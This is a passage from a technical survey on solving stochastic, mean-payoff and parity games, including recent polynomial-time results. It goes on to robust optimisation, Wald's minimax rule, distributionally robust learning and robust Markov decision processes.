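Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published the classic algorithm for these games in 1966. It improves the maximiser's strategy one round at a time. In the example, it works as follows:

1. Begin with any strategy for the maximiser, such as taking the 0.4 gamble.
2. Find the minimiser's best reply. The coin would give the maximiser 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the minimiser prefers the 0.6 gamble. The start is now worth 0.4 and the minimiser's state 0.6.
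3. Look for a move that leads to something better than the current one. Handing over the move leads to 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the maximiser switches.
4. Find the best reply to the new strategy. A minimiser who always tossed the coin would get the token back after every tails, so heads would eventually come up and the maximiser would win for certain. The minimiser keeps the 0.6 gamble, and both states are worth 0.6.
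5. Look for another switch. The only alternative is worth 0.4, so the algorithm stops.

One switch has raised the value of the start from 0.4 to 0.6. The minimiser never has a reason to choose the coin, because it would be better for them than the 0.6 gamble only if the start were worth less than 0.2, and the maximiser can always secure 0.4 there.

A switch can't lower the value of any state. Let v be the list of values under the old strategy. If the maximiser makes one move with the new strategy and then receives the old value of the next state, the result is at least v in every state, whatever the minimiser does. Repeating the move many times preserves this inequality, so the new strategy is worth at least v everywhere, and more where the maximiser switched. The algorithm therefore never returns to an old strategy, and it must stop because there are finitely many strategies. When no switch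 helps, the values satisfy the optimality equations, and the strategy is optimal.

With 50 states and two moves in each, the maximiser has about 10¹⁵ pure stationary strategies, but strategy iteration usually visits only a handful. For decades no one could rule out a polynomial bound on the number of rounds. In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which the standard version, which changes the move in every state where a change helps, takes exponentially many rounds. The successive strategies in these games follow the pattern of a binary counter.

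Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's bound for policy iteration also holds with two players, so strategy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor γ is fixed. This doesn't settle whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time, because reducing them to discounted games requires a discount factor very close to 1. With ten states and payoffs up to 1,000, 1 − γ is already one four-millionth. Lu and colleagues cite a result that with chance moves, even a one-player game with a single chance state may need a discount factor exponentially close to 1.

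*Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (Loff and Skomra, 2024) helps to explain why algorithms for games without chance moves do well in practice. It gives a version of strategy iteration that runs in polynomial time with high probability after random noise is added to the payoffs. The guarantee for mean-payoff games originally required a special kind of graph, but Soleymani and Farina report that two groups have since removed this condition. The result is less informative about parity games because their payoffs are powers of n. Noise large enough to matter for the highest priority would swamp the payoffs for the lowest ones and so change the game.

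### Subexponential and quasipolynomial algorithms

Parity games were the first of these games to be solved in quasipolynomial time. In *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017) solved a game with n states and m priorities in about $n^{\log m+6}$ steps, where the best earlier bound had been $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$. If m is fixed, the time is of order n⁵ plus a term that depends on m. Their algorithm keeps a very short record of the play, which is enough to detect that one player has completed a winning cycle. Researchers tried to extend such techniques to mean-payoff games, but according to Dorfman and Zwick this brought no significant improvement.

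For the other games, the fastest general algorithms were randomised. Random action removal takes out a random action that the current strategy does not use, solves the smaller game recursively, and then restores the action. If the restored action brings no improvement, the strategy is optimal. Otherwise the player switches to it and the procedure starts again from the better strategy. An improved analysis in July 2026 gave a bound of

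$$e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$$

for n states and m ≥ 2n actions. For 100 states with two actions each, the square root is about 8.3. Trying every combination of actions would correspond to an exponent of about 69. The O hides a constant, so these figures show only how the two bounds grow.

In the same year, deterministic algorithms also reached subexponential time. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first one for simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games, which they obtained from a general method for finding the fixed points of contractions.

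The quasipolynomial bounds followed within months. OpenAI's preprint on mean-payoff games without chance moves is dated 25 September 2026, and one on stochastic mean-payoff games is dated 5 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them in a group of papers on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. For an input of L bits, the October algorithm finds the states of nonnegative value in

$$2^{O((\log L)^2)}$$

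bit operations. Soleymani and Farina independently reached a quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games through their algorithm for contractions. They note that OpenAI's algorithms rely on the monotonicity of the value operator, which their own does not need.

### Polynomial time without chance moves

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues solved mean-payoff games without chance moves in strongly polynomial time. Parity games can therefore also be solved in polynomial time, by the first reduction above.

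Their method is a two-sided relative of strategy iteration. It treats a discounted game first and keeps a strategy for each player. Best replies to the two strategies give a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on the value of each state s. Let W be the largest gap between them. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Take the midpoint of the two bounds in every state as a guess.
2. Solve the game's equations for corrections to this guess, cutting off every correction at W/4 in either direction.
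3. Use the actions from this solution to change each player's strategy, but only in states where they promise a better bound than the current one.

Neither bound gets worse in any state, and the largest gap shrinks to at most W/2. Step 2 is the hard part, and Lu and colleagues carry it out with their polynomial-time lemma on fixed points.

Halving the gap is not enough for a strongly polynomial bound, because the number of halvings could depend on the digits of the payoffs. But the gap is always the difference between the payoffs of two pairs of pure stationary strategies, and Lu and colleagues show that all such differences fall into a polynomial number of clusters, each narrow enough to cross in polynomially many halvings. For example, if a game has payoffs of 1 and 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the possible gaps may all lie near these two sizes. A gap that drops out of the upper cluster then lands directly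 in the lower one, and the algorithm skips more than 3,000 halvings. Once the gap leaves the lowest cluster, it must be 0, so both strategies are optimal.

### Adding chance moves

Lu and colleagues extend the algorithm to games with chance moves by removing one chance state at a time. In the example, the 0.4 and 0.6 gambles become final states with those values, and x is the unknown value of the coin toss. The minimiser has to know whether x is above 0.6. The algorithm therefore assumes that x is 0.6 and solves the game with the coin toss replaced by a final state of that value. The start is then worth 0.6, so the coin toss would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. This is more than the assumed 0.6, so the true x must also be above 0.6, and the minimiser avoids the coin toss. The algorithm chooses this move without computing the true value of x, which is 0.8.

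Every comparison that involves x may require a complete solution of the smaller game. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time, and a game with k of them takes

$$N^{O(2^k)}$$

operations, where N is about the number of states and arrows. This is strongly polynomial for any fixed k. Ten chance states, however, multiply the exponent by about a thousand. Earlier algorithms also did well when chance states were few. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen had solved simple stochastic games with k fair coins in time of order k2ᵏ(k log k + n), which is far better for Condon's games but does not cover arbitrary payoffs.

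In his post of 28 November 2026, Kalai lists the general result, a polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal strategies in stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information and any number of chance states. This answers the question about Condon's games that had been open since 1992. Through the equivalences, it also covers turn-based discounted, mean-payoff and parity games with chance moves.

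The same conclusion follows from results described above. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that a polynomial-time method for approximating the fixed points of contractions would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. Lu and colleagues' lemma provides such a method. To apply it to Condon's games, one alters them so that every move ends in a loss with an exponentially small probability, then approximates the values of the altered game to enough digits to tell the best action in each state from the others. A polynomial number of digits is enough because the relevant fractions have polynomial length.

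For games with many chance states, neither this argument nor the bound for fixed k gives a strongly polynomial algorithm.

### When the values don't give the strategies

In a discounted game, a player who knows the values of all states can find an optimal strategy by choosing the best action in each. In a mean-payoff game, knowing the values may not be enough. Suppose the minimiser controls state A and the maximiser controls state B. In either state, the player can stay for a payoff of 0 or move to the other state. Moving from A to B gives a payoff of −1, and moving from B to A gives 0. Both states have value 0, so the values don't distinguish the maximiser's two actions in B. Staying is optimal, but if the maximiser always moves to A, the minimiser can always move back, making the average payoff −1/2.

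Both states have value 0, because each player can stay, and a single payment of −1 does not affect a long-run average. A maximiser in B who knows only these values has no reason to prefer staying to moving. But if the maximiser moves every time, the minimiser can always move back, and the payoffs then alternate between 0 and −1, for an average of −1/2.

Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies when the values are known is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game without them. They first turn a game into one in which every state has the original game's highest value, without knowing that value. They then make a copy of the new game with all values negated and combine the two into a game whose values are the averages, which are all 0. Knowing these values doesn't help, but optimal strategies for the combined game can be used to find the original game's highest value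 and some of the states that have it. Removing these states and repeating the procedure eventually solves the game. The result also holds if one player's optimal strategy is known and only the other's is missing.

Discounting supplies the missing information. In the two-state game, the minimiser in A can collect the −1 once, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0 with any discount factor. These values show that the maximiser does better to stay. Lu and colleagues compute a discount factor so close to 1 that every pair of strategies optimal at that factor is also optimal for the long-run average. They solve the game with that discount factor, then find the long-run averages from a linear system.

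### What the new algorithms do not cover

The polynomial-time result for exact solutions covers only games in which the players take turns. So far, polynomial-time algorithms for games with simultaneous moves can only approximate the values of discounted games. The result also does not cover games with hidden cards, even when the players take turns, because a player does not know the current state.

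Soleymani and Farina list several problems that don't look like games but are equivalent to mean-payoff games without chance moves, so Lu and colleagues' algorithm means that they can now be solved in polynomial time too. One is deciding whether a system of tropical linear inequalities has a solution. In these inequalities, the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. They occur in scheduling, where a job can begin only when the latest of several earlier jobs has finished.

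The new theorems change little for anyone who needs to solve a game now. The fixed-point lemma is as impractical here as it is for simultaneous moves, while strategy iteration usually stops after a few rounds. Its answers are also easy to check, since computing a best reply to each strategy shows whether both are optimal. The theorems do imply that when a solver stalls on a particular game, the cause is the method rather than the problem, which makes it more reasonable to look for a faster practical algorithm.

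In verification, the size of the game is often the bigger obstacle. A parity game built from a temporal-logic formula can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula, and an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states does not help when there are too many states to write down.

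## Robust optimisation and nature as an opponent

Abraham Wald brought the minimax rule into statistics. In his model, a statistician chooses an action without knowing the true state of the world. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state, and an experiment supplies evidence about the state. A decision rule fixes an action for every possible result of the experiment, and its risk in a state is its expected loss there. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that Wald proposed in 1939 to choose the rule with the smallest maximum risk across states. He did not want the answer to depend on a prior, a probability distribution over the states that the statistician holds before seeing the evidence. After von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared in 1944, he recognised the problem as a zero-sum game in which nature picks the state.

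Suppose an inspector tests one part from a batch and must then accept or reject the batch. A tenth of the parts are defective in a good batch and half in a bad one, and a wrong decision carries a loss of 1. Following the test has a risk, or expected loss, of 0.1 with a good batch and 0.5 with a bad one. Always rejecting has a risk of 1 with a good batch and 0 with a bad one. Following the test with probability 5/7 and otherwise rejecting gives a risk of 5/14, about 0.36, with either kind of batch.

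No rule has a smaller maximum risk. If nature makes the batch good with probability 5/14, following the test and always rejecting both have an expected loss of 5/14, and the other rules do worse. Nature's optimal mixed strategy is therefore the prior least favourable to the inspector. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* likewise treats nature's mixed strategy as a probability measure and the statistician's as a randomised decision rule. Wald (1949) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that minimax rules exist under weak conditions, even when the set of possible distributions is not compact.

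### Plans that must hold for all the data

Robust optimisation applies the same rule to planning problems with uncertain data. The uncertainty set U contains every version of the data that the decision has to withstand, and the robust decision is the one whose worst outcome over that set is best:

$$\min_x\;\max_{u\in U}\; f(x,u),$$

where f is the cost of decision x when the data are u. Allen Soyster studied linear programs of this kind in 1973. In his model, a plan must work even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call "extremely conservative".

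In their 1999 paper, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski let the coefficients of a constraint vary together inside an ellipsoid, where they cannot all reach their extremes at the same time. They were concerned with hard constraints, which must not be violated even slightly. For example, a slight unplanned force can make a badly designed bridge unstable, and a chemical plant cannot use more of an intermediate product than its earlier stages have made. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simpler limit, a budget Γ on how many coefficients may deviate fully in one constraint.

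### How duality removes the inner maximum

A robust constraint stands for infinitely many ordinary ones, one for each version of the data. Duality reduces them to a few. Take a constraint a·x ≤ b in which each coefficient may differ from its nominal value $\bar a_j$ by at most $\delta_j$, so that the uncertainty set is a box. The plan must satisfy

$$\bar a\cdot x+\max\Big\{\sum_j d_jx_j \;:\; -\delta_j\le d_j\le\delta_j\Big\}\;\le\; b .$$

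For a fixed plan x, the maximum is a linear program in the deviations d. With weights $u_j\ge0$ on the constraints $d_j\le\delta_j$ and $w_j\ge0$ on $-d_j\le\delta_j$, its dual is

$$\text{minimise }\sum_j\delta_j(u_j+w_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_j-w_j=x_j .$$

When $x_j$ is written as a difference of two nonnegative numbers, their sum is smallest if one of them is 0, so the minimum is $\sum_j\delta_j|x_j|$. By strong duality, this is also the most that nature can add to the left-hand side. The robust constraint is therefore the nominal one with a penalty on the absolute size of the decision.

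The planner does not have to compute the minimum separately. The constraint holds exactly when some admissible u and w satisfy

$$\bar a\cdot x+\sum_j\delta_j(u_j+w_j)\le b,$$

so u and w can join x as variables in one linear program. A budget Γ also leads to a linear program, by the same steps. OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 therefore solves both kinds of robust problem in strongly polynomial time. An ellipsoid gives the penalty $\sqrt{\sum_j(\delta_jx_j)^2}$, which is not linear, but interior-point methods handle it in polynomial time.

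In the workshop example, a table needs two hours of painting and a shelf needs one. If these times can be off by up to half an hour for a table and a quarter of an hour for a shelf, the original plan of two tables and two shelves could need 7.5 painting hours, when only 6 are available. The robust plans are as follows, with fractions read as averages over many days.

| Deviations allowed | Tables | Shelves | Earnings |
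|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One time fully off (Γ = 1) | 1.33 | 2.67 | 9.33 |
| An ellipse | 1.09 | 2.91 | 9.09 |
| Both times fully off (box) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

The difference between the sets grows with the number of uncertain coefficients. If 100 of them can each add 1 to the left-hand side, the box requires a reserve of 100 and the ellipsoid a reserve of 10. Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the probability that a plan fails when more coefficients deviate than the budget allows. If n deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, this probability is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. With n = 100 and a budget of 30, it is at most about 1.1 per cent.

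### A linear classifier with shifted inputs

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from its inputs x and assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example with true label y is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. If an adversary may move each input by up to ε, the uncertainty set is a box, and the penalty formula gives the worst margin:

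$$\min_{|d_j|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+d)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j| .$$

For example, let the weights be (2, −1, 1), the inputs (1, 2, 1) and b = 0. The score is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the correct label is +1. With ε = 0.3, the adversary lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.7, 2.3, 0.7). The score falls by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to −0.2, so the classifier mislabels the example. It would still label the example correctly for any ε below 0.25.

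Small shifts add up when there are many inputs. A linear classifier with 10,000 weights of ±0.01 loses 3 from its margin when each input moves by 0.03 in the worst direction. Neural networks have no exact formula for this loss, and finding the worst shift is a hard problem.

### Robustness and regularisation

Machine learning has long penalised large weights for a different purpose. A model that fits its training examples too closely tends to do badly on new ones, so regularisation adds a penalty such as c‖w‖ to the training loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that for one standard classifier, training with this penalty is exactly equivalent to minimising a worst-case loss.

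A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or 0 if the margin is above 1. Let an adversary move the training examples by total distance at most c, and measure distance by ordinary length. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for every w and b

$$\max_{\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \text{hinge}(x_i-d_i)\;=\;\sum_i\text{hinge}(x_i)+c\,\|w\| .$$

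The adversary can always find an example on the wrong side of the boundary and use the whole budget to push it further away, which adds c‖w‖ to the loss. Spreading the budget over several examples cannot add more, because moving an example by one unit raises its loss by at most ‖w‖. The penalty depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any input, the penalty is c times the sum of the absolute weights.

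The equality holds only when no linear classifier can separate the data. An example with a margin of 10 still has a hinge loss of 0 after a small shift, so on separable data the penalised loss may exceed the true worst case. The equality also requires the adversary to divide a total movement of c among all the examples. If each of 1,000 examples could move by c, the total movement could be 1,000 times as large. Ordinary regularisation therefore corresponds to a much weaker adversary than one who can shift every input the classifier receives.

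Xu and colleagues go further and attribute support vector machines' good performance on new data to robustness. They treat new examples as slightly moved copies of the training examples and prove that, with enough data, nearly all the new examples can be paired with training examples within any given distance. The argument divides the space of inputs into small cells and needs many examples per cell. With 20 inputs between 0 and 1 and a distance of 1/2, there are more than 10¹⁹ cells. The proof therefore describes what happens as the amount of data grows without bound but explains little about training sets of realistic size.

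### Uncertain probabilities

In distributionally robust optimisation, nature picks the probability distribution Q of the data from an uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$, and the designer minimises the worst expected loss:

$$\min_x\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{Q}\big[\text{loss}(x,z)\big],$$

where z is the uncertain data. The set usually surrounds the distribution P observed in a sample.

A divergence ball limits how much the ratios Q(z)/P(z) differ from 1. For the χ² divergence, the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P is at most r. If r is small enough to keep all the probabilities nonnegative, the worst expected loss is the observed mean plus √r times the standard deviation of the loss. For example, if losses of 0 and 10 are equally likely in the sample and r = 0.04, nature shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected loss rises from 5 to 6. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*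 (2024) gives dual forms of the worst case for general divergences.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that many divergence balls, including those based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, give no probability to outcomes missing from the sample. A dam designed using such a ball has no protection against a flood higher than any on record. Wasserstein balls allow such outcomes because they limit the average distance over which nature moves probability. Moving a probability of 0.1 from a 4-metre flood to a 7-metre one uses 0.3 metres of the allowance. At radius 0 the method averages over the sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that at a large enough radius it becomes classical robust optimisation, since nature can put all the probability on the worst outcome. If the loss changes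 by at most L per unit of distance, nature can raise the expected loss by at most θL within a ball of radius θ.

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for problems that combine several data sources. Each source's uncertainty set may be a Wasserstein ball, a divergence ball or a set defined by the mean and covariance. Nature must choose a distribution that agrees with every source, so it has fewer distributions to choose from than it would with any one source alone.

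General balls can still contain implausible distributions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the training data into known groups and lets nature choose their proportions. Since the expected loss is linear in the proportions, nature does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The training algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses, much as multiplicative weights would.

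Their Waterbirds dataset places pictures of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise hair colour, and blond men are the rare group. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for group-robust training.

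| Dataset and penalty on weights | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, robust | Average, ordinary | Average, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| CelebA, usual | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, strong | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |

With the usual penalty, the networks classified almost every training example correctly, whichever method trained them. This left almost no training loss to reduce in the worst group, and on CelebA the robust method brought no gain. A strong penalty prevented a perfect fit and forced a trade-off between groups. Because that penalty hurt ordinary training on Waterbirds, the fairest comparison there is between ordinary training with the usual penalty and robust training with the strong one, which raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 84.6 per cent. The worst-case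 guarantee covers only the training data, and it needs regularisation to carry over to new examples. The method also requires someone to identify the right groups beforehand.

### When the game against nature has a value

In principle, a designer who chooses first and then faces the worst case can always solve the min-max problem. The problem is a zero-sum game with a value only if nature could choose first and still force the same loss, and Sion's conditions guarantee that it can.

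Distributional uncertainty often satisfies these conditions, because the expected loss is linear in the distribution, and divergence balls, Wasserstein balls and sets of group mixtures are all convex. For example, robust training of a linear classifier with bounded weights and a hinge loss on a fixed list of groups is a game with a value. Ordinary training on the least favourable mixture of the groups then yields the same loss as robust training. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee this for neural networks.

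Uncertain constraints can break the equality even in a linear program. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with nonnegative variables that satisfy $x_1+x_2=1$ and two uncertain constraints,

$$a\,x_1+x_2\ge1,\qquad x_1+(2-a)\,x_2\ge1,\qquad \tfrac12\le a\le\tfrac32 .$$

A planner who knows $a$ can always meet both constraints by choosing (1, 0) if $a$ is at least 1 and (0, 1) otherwise, but a planner who must choose first has no choice that works for every $a$. Such a choice would have to satisfy $x_1/2+x_2\ge1$ and $x_1+x_2/2\ge1$, the constraints at their worst values of $a$. Since $x_1+x_2=1$, adding these gives 3/2 ≥ 2, which is impossible. Nature needs to break only one constraint, so the loss is the larger of the two shortfalls, which is not concave in $a$.

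If nature could toss a hidden coin between a = 1/2 and a = 3/2, every plan would have an average shortfall of 1/4, and the plan (1/2, 1/2) would never fall short by more than that, so the game would have the value 1/4. But the average shortfall is irrelevant to a hard constraint, and the only useful answer is that no plan is safe. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the robust optimum equals the optimum for the worst version of the data when the data of different constraints vary independently and all feasible plans lie in a bounded set.

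In two kinds of problem, the decision-maker must choose first and then face the worst case for that choice. In the first, the opponent sees the decision, as when an attacker has a copy of the classifier. In the second, the options are separate designs and the designer cannot usefully randomise between them. Suppose one bridge loses 10 in a storm and nothing in an earthquake, and another the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss limits the expected loss to 5 in either disaster, provided the disaster does not depend on the toss, but users of the finished bridge still face a possible loss of 10.

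### The case for the worst-case rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known argument for planning for the worst even though nature gains nothing from it. Their argument starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people are indifferent between the colours in each urn but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices, since indifference between the colours in urn B implies a probability of 1/2 for each, the same as in urn A.

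Someone who considers any probability of black between 0.3 and 0.7 possible for urn B, and judges each bet by its lowest expected value, makes exactly these choices. Either bet on urn B is then worth $30, and either bet on urn A $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derive this way of choosing from six axioms about preferences between acts, where an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state:

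1. **Order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same sure lottery does not change which one the person prefers.
3. **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
4. **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
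5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb E_P\,[u(f)].$$

The sixth axiom makes C unique. The standard theory of expected utility requires independence for mixtures with any act, not only with sure lotteries, which rules out any benefit from hedging. An example of this benefit is a fair coin toss between betting on red and on black in urn B. It wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $30. The main step of the proof uses a separating hyperplane, as the proof of the minimax theorem did. For each act, the hyperplane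 yields a probability distribution under which that act's expected value equals its worth and no other act's expected value is below its own worth. These distributions make up the set C.

The argument for Wald's rule needs three premises: the decision-maker knows which distributions are possible but has no basis for weighting them, their preferences should satisfy the axioms, and C should contain all the possible distributions. The theorem does not establish the last premise, because a person who assigns one definite probability to every event also satisfies the axioms, with a C that has a single member. An engineer can therefore accept all six axioms and still plan for less than the full uncertainty set. Nehring (2016) adds that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot reveal the reasoning behind it, so the formula need not describe why people choose as they do.

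### Objections and replies

Leonard Savage, whose theory of personal probability became the standard account of rational choice in economics, examined minimax rules at length in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the preface to the second edition (1972), he called them "ill-founded". The inspector example shows the problem with treating an indifferent nature as hostile. The minimax rule has an expected loss of 0.36 for every batch. If 90 per cent of batches are good, accepting them all without a test has an expected loss of only 0.1.

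Defenders reply that the rule does not assume nature is hostile. It guarantees a result whatever nature does, whereas an inspector who accepts everything is always wrong if the supplier's quality collapses. This is a reason to want the guarantee, but whether it is worth the performance given up to get it depends on how likely the collapse is.

The worst-case rule can also give up a great deal for a tiny gain in the worst case. Suppose crop A loses 100 in a drought and earns 50 in a normal year, while crop B loses 99 in a drought and earns nothing in a normal year. The worst-case rule chooses B. Savage's version of minimax compares each act with the best one available in the same state and minimises the largest shortfall, or regret. The largest regret is 1 for A and 50 for B, so this rule chooses A. But suppose there is also a third crop that breaks even in a drought and loses 60 in a normal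 year. The largest regrets are then 100 for A, 99 for B and 110 for the third crop, so the rule switches from A to B because of an option it does not choose. One of Savage's objections was that the rule therefore does not give a simple ordering of acts.

The economist John Harsanyi criticised the worst-case rule in 1975, in reply to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used it in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who is offered a far better one in Chicago but can take it only by flying. Since the plane might crash, a person following the rule would stay in New York, however small the risk. He thought they should estimate the probabilities and maximise expected utility.

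His example is decisive against a rule based only on outcomes, but much less so against one based on distributions. If the good job is worth 100, the bad one 20 and a crash −1,000,000, and the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, flying has a worst-case expected value of about 99, so the person can take the good job without knowing the exact risk.

This answer depends entirely on the set, and critics object that the set's size is arbitrary. One reply is to choose the size from data. Xu and colleagues suggest a budget that the total disturbance will exceed only with a small chosen probability, and the bound of Bertsimas and Sim can be used similarly. Such methods bring back some of the probabilistic assumptions Wald wanted to avoid, but they require much less than a full prior. If the inspector's records show that between 85 and 95 per cent of batches are good, the worst-case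 rule over that range is to accept every batch, with an expected loss of at most 0.15 instead of 0.36.

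## Decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities

Solving a Markov decision process usually requires estimating its transition probabilities from data. An error in one estimate changes where the process is expected to go next, so its effects can build up over many rounds. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the optimal solution can be very sensitive to these probabilities.

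A robust Markov decision process applies the worst-case rule to this problem. Nature picks a table P of transition probabilities from an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the planner looks for the strategy π whose worst discounted total is best:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots\big].$$

The planner does not know the transition probabilities P but sees the current state. Satia and Lave studied such processes in 1973, but most of the literature follows two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

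### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 in every round, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but ends all later rewards with probability p. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the safe action has value 10. Always choosing the risky action has value v, where v = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)v, so v = 2/(0.1 + 0.9p).

| p | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 13.8 |
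| 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1/9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.1 |

A planner who trusts an estimate of p = 0.1 takes the risky action. If the planner knows only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the worst case is 0.2, and the robust choice is the safe action. Trying the risky action for a while to learn p can't improve the guarantee, because no strategy earns more than 10 on average if p is 0.2.

The range can come from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent, and find the strategy with the best worst case over that region. The strategy earns at least its worst-case value with at least the same confidence. If the risky action ended the stream in 10 of 100 trials, a 95 per cent interval for p runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. Its upper end is above 1/9, so the robust planner still chooses the safe action.

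### The robust Bellman equation

Let $\mathcal P_{sa}$ be the set of distributions over next states that nature may use after action a in state s. The uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if nature can choose from each of these sets independently. Shapiro (2014) credits Epstein and Schneider with the notion of rectangularity. The values of an sa-rectangular process satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

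$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

In the example, the equation is v = max(1 + 0.9v, 2 + 0.72v). At v = 10 the two terms are 10 and 9.2, so 10 solves the equation.

The right-hand side brings any two lists of values closer together by a factor of γ, as the Shapley operator does, so the equation has exactly one solution v. Two guarantees show that v is the value of the robust problem, provided that the sets $\mathcal P_{sa}$ are closed:

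- The planner can secure v by playing an action that attains the maximum in each state. Shapley's argument for stochastic games shows that this works whatever distributions nature uses.
- Nature can hold the planner to v by using a distribution that attains the minimum for each state and action. Every action then yields at most v(s), so even a strategy with memory can't do better.

Only the second guarantee needs rectangularity, which ensures that the separately chosen distributions form a table in 𝒫. Without rectangularity, the planner is still guaranteed at least v, but v may be lower than the true worst case.

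Value iteration works as before. In the example, it selects the risky action when five or fewer rounds remain and the safe one when there are more, because the rewards left in the last few rounds are not worth protecting. For many common sets, the inner minimum adds little computation. If the set contains all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of an estimate, duality reduces the minimum to a search over a single number. Nilim and El Ghaoui found in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that the worst-case complexity is then the same as without robustness.

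A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states. Nature's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The planner may then need a mixture $\pi_s$ of actions in each state, and the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

For the second guarantee, nature now needs a single choice $P_s$ under which every action gives at most v(s). The minimax theorem guarantees that such a choice exists if $\mathcal P_s$ is convex and compact. Grand-Clément (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026) points out that Sion's theorem does not apply to the discounted total, which need not be quasi-concave in the strategy or quasi-convex in the probabilities. The proof instead applies the theorem to one state at a time, with the values of the next states held fixed.

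### Translation to stochastic games and back

An sa-rectangular process is a turn-based game. The planner picks an action a in state s, and play moves to an intermediate state (s, a), where nature picks the distribution of the next state. Each round takes two moves, so each move has a discount factor of √γ. Nature sees the planner's action before choosing, so the planner gains nothing by randomizing.

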